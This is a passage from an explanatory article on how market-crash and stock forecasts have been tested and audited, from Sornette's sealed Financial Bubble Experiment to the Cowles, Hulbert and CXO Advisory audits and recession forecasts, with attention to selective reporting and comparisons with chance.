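| November 2009 | Gold to turn around 28 November | Peak on 2 December, then a fall of 13% | Price records |

On a fairly generous reading, six of the 13 forecasts were roughly right: October 1997, the Nikkei, precious metals, oil, Shanghai, and gold in 2009. This would be a respectable record if the 13 were a complete list, because most of the successful forecasts named a date to within a few weeks and the falls that followed were large.

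Nobody knows how complete the list is. Forecasters have much more reason to write up a success than a failure, and most of these forecasts come from papers by the people who made them. The 1995 bond forecast became public only because an investor who had put $1 million on it worked with critics of the method. A similar failed forecast that nobody traded on would probably have gone unreported.

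## Forecasts sealed in advance: the Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began an experiment designed to ensure that failed forecasts were reported. They wrote down when they expected particular bubbles to end, kept the documents secret for about six months and then made all of them public.

In the first volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) set out to test two hypotheses: that researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends, and that they can predict a date range for its end more reliably than chance. The team argued that only advance forecasts could test these hypotheses fairly.

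### How the sealing worked

The procedure had five steps:

1. The group scanned thousands of price series each week for stretches that the log-periodic model fits well, and picked the assets with the strongest signals.
2. For each asset they fitted the model to many overlapping stretches of prices and to artificial copies of the data. Each fit gave a critical time. The middle 60% of these dates formed a narrow window for the end of the bubble, and the middle 90% formed a wide one.
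3. They wrote the forecast in a PDF file and computed its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint.
4. They published only the hash, in a document on arXiv, the public archive that had also dated the Nikkei forecast. Each new forecast added a hash to the document, and the archive kept the old versions.
5. On a date announced in advance they released the PDF files, so that anyone could recompute the hashes and compare.

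A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, 64 characters for SHA-256. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Publishing the hash therefore commits the forecasters to a text without revealing it.

The group's first hashes used MD5, an older function with a known weakness. In 2007, cryptographers made 12 PDF files that each named a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election but all had the same MD5 hash. A dishonest forecaster could use the same method to publish one hash for several forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. After readers raised concerns, the group added SHA-2 hashes on 6 November, four days after the first release and long before any outcome was known.

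This design prevents the group from rewriting a forecast, and a missing forecast would be easy to notice because its hash would remain on the archive without a matching file. It also avoids the problem that a public warning can change the market. The group promised to report every case and said it was not running a similar experiment elsewhere.

### What the seal leaves open

Sornette and colleagues sealed their forecasts without setting a rule for scoring them. They acknowledged this in the first document, where they wrote that one would have liked "to state a precise definition of successes" but left that for future work.

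The omission is serious because about a third of bubbles end without a crash, according to a preliminary estimate in *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), which Sornette co-wrote. The group therefore forecast a "change of regime", which could be a crash, a plateau or slower growth.

When the group opened its first forecasts in May 2010, it judged them by the largest fall in price since the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate, but set no threshold for any of these. The last two measures also tend to make such forecasts look good, because the group had picked assets whose prices had been rising unusually fast, and such growth normally slows whether or not there was a bubble.

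It would have helped to fix the scoring rule and the comparison with chance in advance, as a later sealed test did. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, sealed lists of medical research topics that a computer program predicted would grow. Gracia fixed the rule and the comparison as well, since a seal can show when someone wrote a list but not whether its predictions are any good. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of publications triples within three years and reaches 100.

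The comparison with chance depends heavily on which topics the random picks are drawn from. In Gracia's tests on past data, 120 random picks would have included 1.8 successes on average if drawn from all topics, and 26.7 if drawn from the program's own shortlist. The equivalent for the bubble experiment would be a set of assets that had risen just as fast but lacked the log-periodic pattern. The group had no such comparison and wrote that "better than chance" remained to be quantified.

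### Four assets, 2009 to 2010

The first round covered Brazil's main share index, an index of euro corporate bonds, gold and cotton. The group sealed the first three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the cotton forecast on 23 December.

| Asset | Narrow window (60%) | Wide window (90%) | What the price did | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | Levelled off, then fell 11% in 30 days | Regime changed within the window |
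| Euro corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year | Regime changed before publication |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days | Regime changed within the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | 5 December 2009 to 9 April 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then rose steeply | Bubble still growing |

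The group thus claimed two clear successes, Brazil and gold. If success instead means a fall of at least 10% that began inside the wide window, the two successes are gold and cotton. Brazil fails under this rule because its fall began about two weeks after the window closed. Only gold succeeds under both rules, so the results for Brazil and cotton, half of the assets, depend on which rule is used.

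The bond forecast failed. The growth rate had dropped in August and September, one to two months before publication, and the largest later fall was 0.7%. The bond forecast also had by far the weakest signal. Only 11 of the 619 stretches of prices (2%) gave an acceptable fit, compared with 33% for Brazil and 28% for gold. The group said that a new "bubble index" would have excluded the bond index, but they had developed it while watching the outcomes of these forecasts.

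All four wide windows opened before the group published the corresponding hash. The gold window was nearly 11 months long, and the group declared success four months before it closed. Gold passed its December high in the second week of May 2010, and on 12 May the group listed gold as a bubble again, this time priced in Swiss francs.

Wide windows are to be expected even when prices follow the model. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) tested their fitting method on artificial prices generated from the model's formula with added noise. Sixty days before the critical time, the estimates were four days early on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. This is more precise than Brée and colleagues had found, but it still gives a 90% window of more than two months.

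ETH Zurich's press release, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), gave a more favourable account of the results than the group's own report, dated the previous day. The press release stated that all four assets had shown a regime shift within the window or shortly before it, but the report described cotton as still in a bubble "without showing a clear change of regime". The price of cotton rose by more than half between May and November, so the group was right that the bubble was still growing but had wrongly forecast when it would end.

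### How often prices fall 10% anyway

Three of the four assets fell by 11% to 13% after the forecasts, which sounds impressive until one asks how often such assets fall that far in six months. A rough answer comes from assuming that the price moves at random, with no trend and a yearly volatility of $\sigma$. The chance that a period of $T$ years contains a drawdown of at least 10%, measured on daily closes, is then about

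$$P \approx 1-\frac{4}{\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{\pi^2\sigma^2T}{8d^2}\right),\qquad d \approx 0.105+0.073\,\sigma$$

The 0.105 is a 10% fall expressed in logarithms, and the term after it corrects for ignoring the highs and lows between closes. Prices in a bubble are by definition rising, so the table also gives the chance for a price that trends upward by about 20% a year.

| Yearly volatility | No trend | Rising about 20% a year |
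|---|---|---|
| 15% | 54% | 26% |
| 20% | 77% | 58% |
| 25% | 90% | 80% |

Volatility is typically about 20% for gold and 25% or more for Brazilian shares and cotton. If the three moved independently, all three would have a 10% drawdown in the same six months between 37% and 62% of the time. One would therefore expect these falls without any forecasting skill.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because real markets have long calm spells. A fall is also less likely to start inside a given window than to occur at some point in six months, so the gold forecast deserves credit because gold's fall began in the narrow window. But a 10% drawdown over six months is too common in such assets to be evidence by itself.

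### Seven assets, 2010

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, listed seven bubbles as of 12 May 2010. For cotton, gold and oil they claimed only that a bubble existed. For the other four they also gave time windows for when the bubble would end.

| Asset | Narrow window (60%) | Wide window (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 June to 5 July | 16 May to 22 July |
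| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 June to 4 August | 23 May to 16 September |
| Nasdaq | 5 July to 12 August | 28 May to 19 August |
| US property shares | 18 May to 16 July | 13 May to 22 August |

They uploaded the hash on 31 May, when all four wide windows had already opened. The Nasdaq had peaked on 23 April, five weeks before its window opened, so the forecast missed that turning point.

The group named the assets on the archive in November 2010 but published its assessment of the outcomes only on the university's website. The hash on the public archive guarantees that the forecast survives unaltered, but it does not protect the assessment.

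The group could also choose the currency, and it priced all the metals and other commodities in francs after pricing gold and cotton in dollars in the first round. This time it made the choice before the outcome was known, which is an improvement on repricing the S&P 500 after a forecast had failed.

### Twenty-seven assets and one week in November

The third round was by far the largest. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25 of them. They sealed the list on 11 November 2010, uploaded its hash the next day and opened the file on 2 May 2011.

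They scored each forecast themselves as 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), and called the scores "somewhat subjective". Here are the scores for the 25 assets with windows.

| Score | Diagnosing the bubble | Forecasting its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 15 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Blank | 0 | 2 |

The scores for copper and sugar are blank. The three failures are Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment hire company United Rentals. The success rate for forecasting the end of the bubble is 65% without the blanks and 60% if they count as failures. India's Sensex index oddly scored 0 for the existence of the bubble and 1 for the forecast of its end.

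If each of the 23 scored forecasts had a 50% chance of success without any skill, 15 or more would succeed about 11% of the time. Fifteen successes are therefore not strong evidence of skill, even if the forecasts are independent.

The 25 forecasts are far from independent. Woodard and colleagues marked with an asterisk every asset that had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the analysis. At least 20 of the 25 have an asterisk. Starbucks, United Rentals, Jakarta's share index and the technology company F5 Networks clearly do not. Of these four forecasts, only the one for F5 scored 1.

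Many of the assets on the list overlap. The Nasdaq-100, an index of computer shares and an index of internet shares have many companies in common. The list also includes two broad commodity indexes alongside copper, corn, cotton, silver and sugar, and the shares of Freeport-McMoRan, which mines copper. When investors sold both shares and commodities that November, most of the assets on the list fell at once.

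Of the 25 wide windows, 23 include 10 November. A single market-wide dip on that date could therefore make almost the whole list look right. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 25 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about two. The true correlation is unknown, but with at least 20 corrections in one week it is unlikely to be small. Woodard and colleagues recognised this correlation and discussed it in their analysis, although they still scored the assets one by one.

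For some assets, the group may have been forecasting a turn that had already started, because a correction within three days of 10 November could have begun on 7 November, five days before the upload. Recognising a turn within days would still be useful to an investor, but it is a different and easier task than forecasting one.

Many of the corrections also didn't last. The S&P 500 lost about 4% between 5 and 16 November, but by the end of April 2011 it was 11% above its November high. Three Nasdaq-related indexes nevertheless scored 1 for the end of their bubbles. Cotton, whose narrow window was two days long, also scored 1 because it fell steeply in mid-November as forecast. But its price later passed the November peak and was above $2 a pound in March 2011. The bubble was not over in November, although selling cotton at the forecast date and buying it back two weeks later would have been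 very profitable.

### Why the experiment avoided great crashes

Sornette and colleagues explained in their first report why their forecasts concerned modest corrections. Great crashes such as those of 1987, 2000 and 2008 come once or twice a decade, and the group wrote that a reliable statistical conclusion about them would take "too long in relation to, say, an academic career". The group expected to encounter such "monsters" if the experiment continued.

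This is sensible, but it limits what the experiment could establish. A researcher working for 35 years would see between about four and seven great crashes. Testing on smaller corrections gives more cases, but success with them carries over to crashes only if the same mechanism causes both. Sornette has long argued that the largest falls differ in kind from smaller ones. In *How we can predict the next financial crisis*, a 2013 talk, he called them "dragon-kings" and said that special mechanisms produce them. If he is right, a record of forecasting 10% dips, good or bad, is little evidence of whether crashes can be forecast.

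### After the experiment

In the same talk, Sornette called the experiment "a new way of doing science" and said its design protected the group from the accusation of releasing only its successes. The claim is fair for the sealed forecasts, but the talk gave no scores for them. Sornette went on to describe forecasts the group had published openly, such as those for Shanghai in 2007 and 2009.

Another forecast, announced on the group's website on 21 May 2013, was that the US stock market would change course. Sornette later told TED, which hosted his talk, that the market had peaked the next day and then gone "down and sideways", and that this clearly confirmed the forecast. The S&P 500 did lose 5.8% by 24 June, but by 11 July it had closed above its May high, and it finished the year 11% higher than on the day of the forecast. The forecast was a success only if such a brief fall counts as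 a "change of course".

The group then moved towards regular monitoring, which also avoids selective reporting because it can't skip the bad months when it publishes on schedule. From 2012 to 2016 the group reported twice a year on the risk of a housing bubble in Switzerland, and Ardila Alvarez (2016) collected these reports in a doctoral thesis under Sornette. The group also published a monthly Global Bubble Status Report on many markets.

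The July 2017 report classified more than 36% of stocks as being in a bubble, up from 32% a month earlier. The investment website Financial Sense covered this under the headline *A Supercomputer Is Betting on a Market Crash in the Months Ahead* (2017), but the group had said only that it expected corrections over longer periods, without giving a date. The S&P 500 rose about another 18% before its next 10% fall, which began in late January 2018. A bubble signal covering a third of all stocks is hard to use as a crash warning, and monthly diagnoses need a fixed scoring rule as much as sealed forecasts do.

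No outside researcher appears to have published a full scoring of the experiment. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* quoted Silvio Borner, an economist at Basel University, who thought Sornette had some very good points but found the claim "quite daring". Borner said timing was crucial because an investor who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything. In *You Should Look at Didier Sornette's Work Again*, LeCompte discussed the group's account of its Chinese forecasts and argued that readers should be sceptical when forecasters report their own successes. LeCompte wanted to see what an investor would have earned from a reasonably large sample of the group's advance forecasts, and the 33 sealed windows could be a starting point for that test.

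### Sealed market tests since then

By 2026 researchers testing computer models on markets commonly used hashes, but mostly to seal a plan for analysing existing prices. This prevents them from changing the plan after seeing the results, but it doesn't prove that they hadn't looked at the prices before writing it. A sealed forecast does prove this, because the prices it covers don't exist yet.

The hash also needs a date from an outside source. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) describes a plan hashed on the researchers' own machines, and notes that this shows the files are unchanged but not when they were frozen. The bubble experiment avoided this problem in 2009 by using the archive's dates. Gracia had the hashes dated through the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can easily rewrite.

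Other researchers have added protections that the bubble experiment lacked. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) locked the 2026 prices behind a check of the hash of its plan and code, and logged every access to them. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) tested trading strategies on prices from January 2022 to September 2024, under a plan that banned reporting only the better version or only a favourable part of the period. The researchers also predicted in writing that growth would be well below what they had seen in development.

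Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, used S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 futures to test AI models trained to forecast many kinds of data. The plan required a model's average error to be at least 0.5% lower than that of a forecast of no change. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, market and horizon met this requirement on prices from January 2025 to spring 2026, at horizons from five minutes to two hours. In a further check on September and October 2026, none of 120 combinations met it.

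Upadhyay also tested daily forecasts. One model ranked the next day's Nasdaq returns better than chance over 349 trading days, a result luck alone would match 1.5% of the time. Trading on its forecasts earned $4,682, while holding the contract for the whole period earned $13,587. The ranking ability disappeared in a later 119-day period. On S&P 500 futures, the same model showed no clear ability in the earlier period and a strong result in the later one. A forecaster who could choose which market and period to report could therefore have shown two successes and no failures.

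## Audits of many forecasters

An auditor who collects every forecast from a large group of forecasters doesn't have to rely on the ones they choose to report. The auditor can also calculate how good the best record in the group would look by luck alone. Researchers have audited stock market forecasters in this way since the 1930s and have found little skill.

Most forecasts in these audits are about whether the market will go up or down, not about crashes. That gives the auditors thousands of cases instead of a handful, but a forecaster can be right in most months and still miss a major crash.

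### Cowles and the random forecasters

Alfred Cowles, founder of an economics research institute called the Cowles Commission, published the first well-known audit, *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, in 1933. He followed the market forecasts of 24 financial publications from January 1928 to June 1932. In 1931, when the market fell 54%, they issued 16 bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones.

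Cowles compared the publications' records with 24 imaginary records of random buying and selling, an early use of simulation in finance. Indexology Blog's *Eighty One Years Later* (2013) calls his comparisons with market averages and random portfolios "thoroughly modern". As a group, the publications did 4% a year worse than the average random record. The best random records matched the forecasters' greatest gains, Cowles wrote in a passage quoted by the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor. The worst publications lost more than the worst random records, so bad results were harder to attribute to chance than good ones.

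Cowles also examined William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal* who forecast the market for 26 years. Hamilton made 90 calls on changes in the market, of which half were right and half wrong. Following them from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% from holding the stocks in the Dow, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*.

However, Hamilton's advice reduced investors' risk by keeping them out of the market some of the time. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar adjusted for risk in *The Dow Theory* (1998) and found that Hamilton had done well, with a high Sharpe ratio. Dimand and Veloce point out in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (2010) that Robert Rhea, a follower of the same theory, had published a similar argument in 1933. Whether Hamilton's 90 calls had value therefore depends on the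 benchmark.

### Fifteen years of forecasts, and one success

In a second audit, Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, extended the records of 11 of the 24 publications. Seven of the records ran to July 1943 and the other four to 1938 or 1939. They contained 6,904 forecasts, many of them so vague that the forecaster could later argue for a different reading. Two readers therefore graded each forecast independently for how bullish it was, and Cowles averaged the two grades. He then assumed that an investor would put a matching fraction of their money in stocks, from everything after a fully bullish forecast to nothing after a fully bearish one. The score for a whole record is

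$$I=\frac{\prod_t (1+q_t r_t)}{\prod_t \left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}r_t\right)}-1$$

where $r_t$ is the market's change in week $t$ and $q_t$ is the fraction of money in stocks. The bottom line is the benchmark, an investor who always keeps half their money in stocks, which Cowles took to be the average of all possible forecasting records.

The 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% and the worst fell short by 5.62%. Cowles discounted the best record because, out of 11 forecasters with no ability, one will usually look good. Part of the improvement over the first audit may also come from 13 publications dropping out, if the worst forecasters were the most likely to stop.

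About 68% of the forecasts were bullish and 16% bearish, although bear markets took up 98 of the 186 months and stocks ended the period a third lower than they began. As a group, the forecasters were right in every bull market and wrong in every bear market. Cowles suggested that pessimistic forecasters struggle to stay in business because readers prefer good news.

Cowles then traced the best forecaster's published advice back to 1903. Following it for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% from holding the Dow stocks. This is much better evidence than the 15-year record, because it includes the years before 1928, which Cowles had not used to choose the forecaster.

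The forecasters behind this record followed the prevailing trend and tried to recognise when it had changed, with "no attempt being made to anticipate such an event". They never defined their method precisely enough for two people to apply it and get the same answer.

Cowles thought the method might work because prices have momentum. He and Herbert Jones had counted how often a month's move in stock prices from 1836 to 1935 continued in the same direction the next month, and found 748 continuations (62%) and 450 reversals. Dimand and Veloce report that Cowles and Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that this was partly an artefact of using average prices. When prices rise steadily during a month, the month's average is below its final price, so part of the rise shows up in the next month's average. If each monthly figure averages many daily prices, a purely random series will produce about 58%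 continuations, which would account for most of the apparent momentum.

### Investment newsletters

Later audits looked at newsletters that tell subscribers how much of their money to hold in stocks. Graham and Harvey studied 237 newsletter strategies from 1980 to 1992 in *Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations* (1996). They avoided bias from dropouts by including every strategy from the day its first letter arrived and keeping it in the sample after it ended. Only 13 strategies lasted the whole period.

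A strategy that keeps half its money in cash will lag a rising market but is also less risky. Graham and Harvey therefore compared each of 237 strategies with a fixed mix of stocks and cash that had the same volatility. According to their 1994 working paper, 200 did worse than their matching mixes.

They also tested directly whether the newsletters moved into stocks at the right time. About 58% of the strategies tended to increase their stock holdings before the market rose, but 53% tended to increase them before it fell.

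Graham and Harvey next asked whether a good year predicted another one. The table shows how often a strategy beat the S&P 500 in the following year, after adjusting for risk.

| Length of the run | After beating the S&P 500 every year | After trailing it every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| 2 years | 47.6% | 33.5% |
| 3 years | 45.2% | 28.9% |
| 4 years | 54.5% | 23.8% |

One winning year raises a newsletter's chance of another only from 32% to 37%. Longer winning runs look more useful, but the sample contained only about 30 cases of three winning years in a row, compared with 168 of three losing years. The evidence of persistence is therefore much stronger for bad newsletters than for good ones. In a later study of 326 strategies, *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*, Graham and Harvey (1997) again found no skill in the group as a whole, but thought that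 newsletters on a "hot streak" might be worth following.

Metrick (1999), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, found no such streaks in the stock picks of 153 newsletters. Some newsletters had excellent records, but no more of them than chance would produce, and none more extreme than expected in a sample of that size. Picking stocks is a different skill from timing the market, but this comparison with chance is the right test for any large group of forecasters.

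### The market timers who disappeared

Graham, Harvey and Metrick all used the archive of the *Hulbert Financial Digest*, as the investment research firm CXO Advisory notes. Mark Hulbert founded the digest in 1980. He and his staff subscribed to newsletters anonymously and recorded what readers would have earned by following the advice, according to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*.

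Hulbert's study of market timers comes closest of these audits to testing crash forecasts, because it covers two major bear markets. *Most stock-market-timing newsletters fail, comprehensive study shows* (Livingston, 2019) reports that Hulbert followed the 244 timing strategies that existed in January 2000 until January 2016. Only 77 survived, and only seven of those clearly beat the market, which is 9% of the survivors but less than 3% of the original group. Hulbert also required them to beat the simple old Wall Street rule of selling at the end of April and buying back at the end of October.

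Five of the seven strategies published a clear timing signal, so Livingston could compare how they did in each cycle.

| Strategies | 2000 to 2007 | 2007 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketimer | Beat the simple rule | Similar to the S&P 500, with a 51% loss in the crash |
| Two Timer Digest "consensus" strategies | Beat the simple rule | Similar to the S&P 500 |
| The Chartist | Similar to the S&P 500, with a 44% loss in the crash | Beat the market |
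| Another Timer Digest strategy | Similar to the S&P 500 | Beat the market |

None of the five excelled in both cycles. An investor who chose Marketimer in 2007 for its success in the previous bear market would have had no protection in the next one.

Hulbert also estimated how much of the difference in newsletters' performance is due to luck. Because luck tends to average out over time and skill does not, he used the extra variation in results over short periods, compared with long ones, to measure luck. In *Lessons learned from four decades of tracking advisers' returns*, Hulbert (2017) attributed about 92% of the difference to luck. He has also reported that an adviser in the top quarter over 15 years has an even chance of being in the top quarter over the next 15. But 36 years of data contain only one pair of separate 15-year periods, and few newsletters lasted that long.

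### CXO Advisory's 6,582 forecasts

The best-known modern audit is CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades*. From 2005 to 2012 the firm collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market, including archived ones dating back to the end of 1998. They came from 68 experts, including newsletter writers, bank strategists and television commentators. Only 46.9% of the forecasts were right.

CXO Advisory graded each forecast against the S&P 500 over the period the expert seemed to have in mind. If the expert gave no period, the firm used the interval between that expert's commentaries, so it graded a forecast in a weekly column over one week. It left out forecasts that were too vague to grade or depended on anything other than stock returns. If some parts of a forecast were right and others wrong, the firm counted it once as right and once as wrong.

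Such grading takes judgement, and the firm admitted that some bias against experts was possible. It published every grade, with links to the original commentaries, so that anyone could check them. Several experts objected, including Jack Schannep, who had the third-highest score of the 68.

The choice of experts could also have affected the results, because the media tend to start quoting someone after a dramatic success. After the first 44 forecasts, the experts' combined accuracy was 56.8%. It then fell, and settled near 47% from 2006 on. The firm suggested that many people may begin publishing forecasts because of a lucky start.

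### What a coin-flipper would score

50% is the right benchmark for a score of 47% only if bullish and bearish forecasts are equally likely to come true. The S&P 500 rises in roughly six months out of ten. If a forecast of a rise counts as right whenever the index goes up, someone who predicts a rise every month will score about 60% with no skill.

CXO Advisory tried to remove this advantage by requiring a bullish forecast to beat the market's normal gain, which it put at 0.6% over a month, 4% over six months and 8% over a year. An expert who was bullish for the next six months was therefore counted as wrong if the index rose only 1%. This correction is sensible, but 50% still isn't the right benchmark.

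CXO Advisory's current audit, *Guru Grades* (2026), covers forecasts made since 2022. By 2 December 2026 the firm had counted 1,222, of which 42% were right. Always predicting a rise on the same dates would have scored 62%, because the market had risen unusually fast, and always being bearish would have scored 23%. The last two figures add up to 85% rather than 100%, probably because a small rise makes both kinds of forecast wrong. Choosing between bullish and bearish by coin toss would therefore have scored about 42.5%, almost the same as the experts.

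Twenty-one experts have made enough forecasts for the firm to grade them individually. They made 1,046 of the forecasts, and about 46.7% of these were bullish. If they had issued the same mix of forecasts at random times, their expected score would have been

$$0.467\times 62\% + 0.533\times 23\% \approx 41.2\%$$

Their actual score was 431 out of 1,046, also 41.2%. As a group, the experts did not improve their score by choosing when to be bullish and when to be bearish.

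If a small rise also counted against both bullish and bearish forecasts in the older audit, random guessing would have scored below 50% there too, and 46.9% might be no worse than chance. If the forecasts were independent and 50% were the true benchmark, the experts' shortfall would be about five standard errors. They would then have been reliably worse than chance, and investors could have profited by doing the opposite, so a benchmark below 50% is more plausible.

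### The best of 68

In the 2005–2012 audit, eight experts scored 60% or more. David Nassar had the top score, 68.2%, with 30 of 44 forecasts correct. A coin-flipper would do that well 1.1% of the time, but if 68 coin-flippers made 44 forecasts each, there is a 54% chance that at least one would, so the top score is about what luck would produce.

Ken Fisher's second-place score of 66.4% is harder to attribute to luck because he made 120 forecasts. The chance that any of 68 coin-flippers would match his score over 120 tosses is about 1%. The low scores are also too low to be luck. Robert McHugh, for example, was right in 28.6% of 132 forecasts.

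But these calculations assume that each forecast is independent. CXO Advisory warned that many were not, because experts often repeated a forecast before the period covered by the previous one had ended. After allowing for the different numbers of forecasts, the 68 scores vary nearly three times as much as independent coin tosses would. Luck could explain the whole spread if three successive forecasts from one expert contained about as much information as one independent forecast. Fisher's 120 forecasts would then count as about 40, and at least one of 68 coin-flippers would match his score 73% of the time.

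Scores can also differ without any difference in skill, because a lifelong bull will outscore a lifelong bear in a rising market. Eight experts have grades in both of CXO Advisory's audits, which makes it possible to separate outlook from skill. The last column of the table shows the score that each expert's mix of bullish and bearish forecasts would have earned if made at random times.

| Expert | Right, 2005–2012 audit | Right since 2022 | Bullish share since 2022 | Expected from that share |
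|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 90% | 58% |
| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 49% | 42% |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 14% | 28% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 0% | 23% |
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 36% | 37% |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 2% | 24% |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 13% | 28% |

The correlation between the old and new scores is 0.64, but this seems to reflect mostly each expert's persistent bullishness or bearishness rather than lasting skill. When the new score is measured against what the expert's outlook would have earned, the correlation is −0.04. Neither figure is precise, because there are only eight experts.

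Ed Yardeni has the best score in the current audit, with 36 of 51 forecasts right (71%), compared with about 27 expected from his mostly bullish outlook. The chance that a given forecaster would do that well by luck is a little under 1%, but the chance that at least one of 21 would is about one in seven. He may well have skill, but it would take a few more years of forecasts to tell.

### Weighting by horizon and specificity

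CXO Advisory gave every forecast the same weight, so "the market will be volatile in the next few days" could count as much as a precise forecast for the coming year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, rescored the same experts to correct this. They kept the firm's judgements of right and wrong but gave each forecast a weight, the product of two numbers:

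- For the horizon, 0.25 up to one month, 0.5 up to three months, 0.75 up to nine months and 1 beyond that. Forecasts with no date usually got 0.25.
- For specificity, 1 if an investor could act on the forecast and 0.5 if not.

An expert's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. A computer program assigned the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon". Bailey and colleagues adjusted the keywords using 14 experts whose forecasts they had also weighted by hand. For those same 14 experts, the program's accuracy figures were off by an average of 7.8%.

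About two thirds of the forecasts received the lowest weight for time horizon, because they were short-term or undated. The new weights lowered the scores of 43 of the 68 experts and spread the scores out. Four experts then had scores above 70%, and two had scores below 20%. Bailey and colleagues concluded that some forecasters had done very well but that most had results not significantly different from chance.

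The wider spread is not evidence of skill, because when a few forecasts count for much more than the rest, the score depends on fewer cases and luck plays a larger part. With the mix of weights that Bailey and colleagues report, the 6,627 forecasts in their data carry about as much information as 4,500 equally weighted ones. The loss of information is probably greater than that, because the heaviest weights went to long-term forecasts, which overlap the most. When an expert repeats a one-year forecast every month, each forecast shares 11 of its 12 months with the one before.

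John Buckingham was right in ten of 17 forecasts, which a coin-flipper would match or beat 31% of the time. The new weights raised this score from 59% to 79% and moved Buckingham from 11th place to first, because most of the correct forecasts were medium- or long-term. Long-term forecasts are more useful to investors, so they may deserve more weight, but 17 forecasts are too few to show that anyone can make them accurately.

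### Strategists' year-end targets

Each year, Wall Street strategists, who work for banks and brokers, publish targets for the S&P 500's year-end level. These targets are easy to audit because the index, the level and the date are all fixed in advance. Bailey and colleagues report that Nir Kaissar, a Bloomberg columnist, compared the average target with the outcome from 1999 to 2016 and found a correlation of 0.76.

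That number is less impressive than it sounds, because strategists start from the current level of the index, which is usually fairly close to its level a year later. Using the previous year's close as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.81 over the same years.

Kaissar found that the targets failed mostly around turning points. The next table compares the strategists' errors with those of a forecast of no change from the previous year's close. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

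| Year | Error of the average target | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2002 (average) | +26.2% | +18.9% |
| 2003 | −10.6% | −20.9% |
| 2008 | +64.3% | +62.6% |

The strategists did worse than the no-change forecast in the long decline after 2000 and no better than it in the crash of 2008. They beat it in the recovery of 2003, when their usual forecast of a rise was correct.

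Individual targets can miss even in a quiet year. In January 2015 Tom Lee, a strategist known for optimism, forecast that the index would be at 2,325 a year later. It was at 2,012, so Lee's forecast was 313 points too high. A no-change forecast from the end of 2014 would have been off by 47. Of Lee's forecasts counted in CXO Advisory's current audit, 93% were bullish, but only 43% were right.

Bearish forecasters make equally large errors. Terry Burnham, a professor at Chapman University, forecast in July 2013 that the Dow would fall to 5,000 before it rose above 20,000, and repeated this in May 2014. The Dow passed 20,000 in January 2017 without having dropped below 14,700. Burnham set no date, but he named the index and a result that would prove him wrong, which very few crash forecasters do.

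### Economists and recessions

Economists who forecast growth show the same reluctance to predict a downturn. Loungani (2001), in *How accurate are private sector forecasts?*, studied the consensus forecast, the average of many private economists' forecasts, for a large group of countries. In the 1990s, it predicted only two of 60 recessions a year ahead. He wrote that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished".

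*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which a country's output shrank, which gives 153 recessions. The consensus forecasts made in April of the year before had predicted only five. Forecasters usually cut their growth forecasts as a recession approached, but by too little, and they underestimated its depth until the year was nearly over. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones, so the desire to please clients is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

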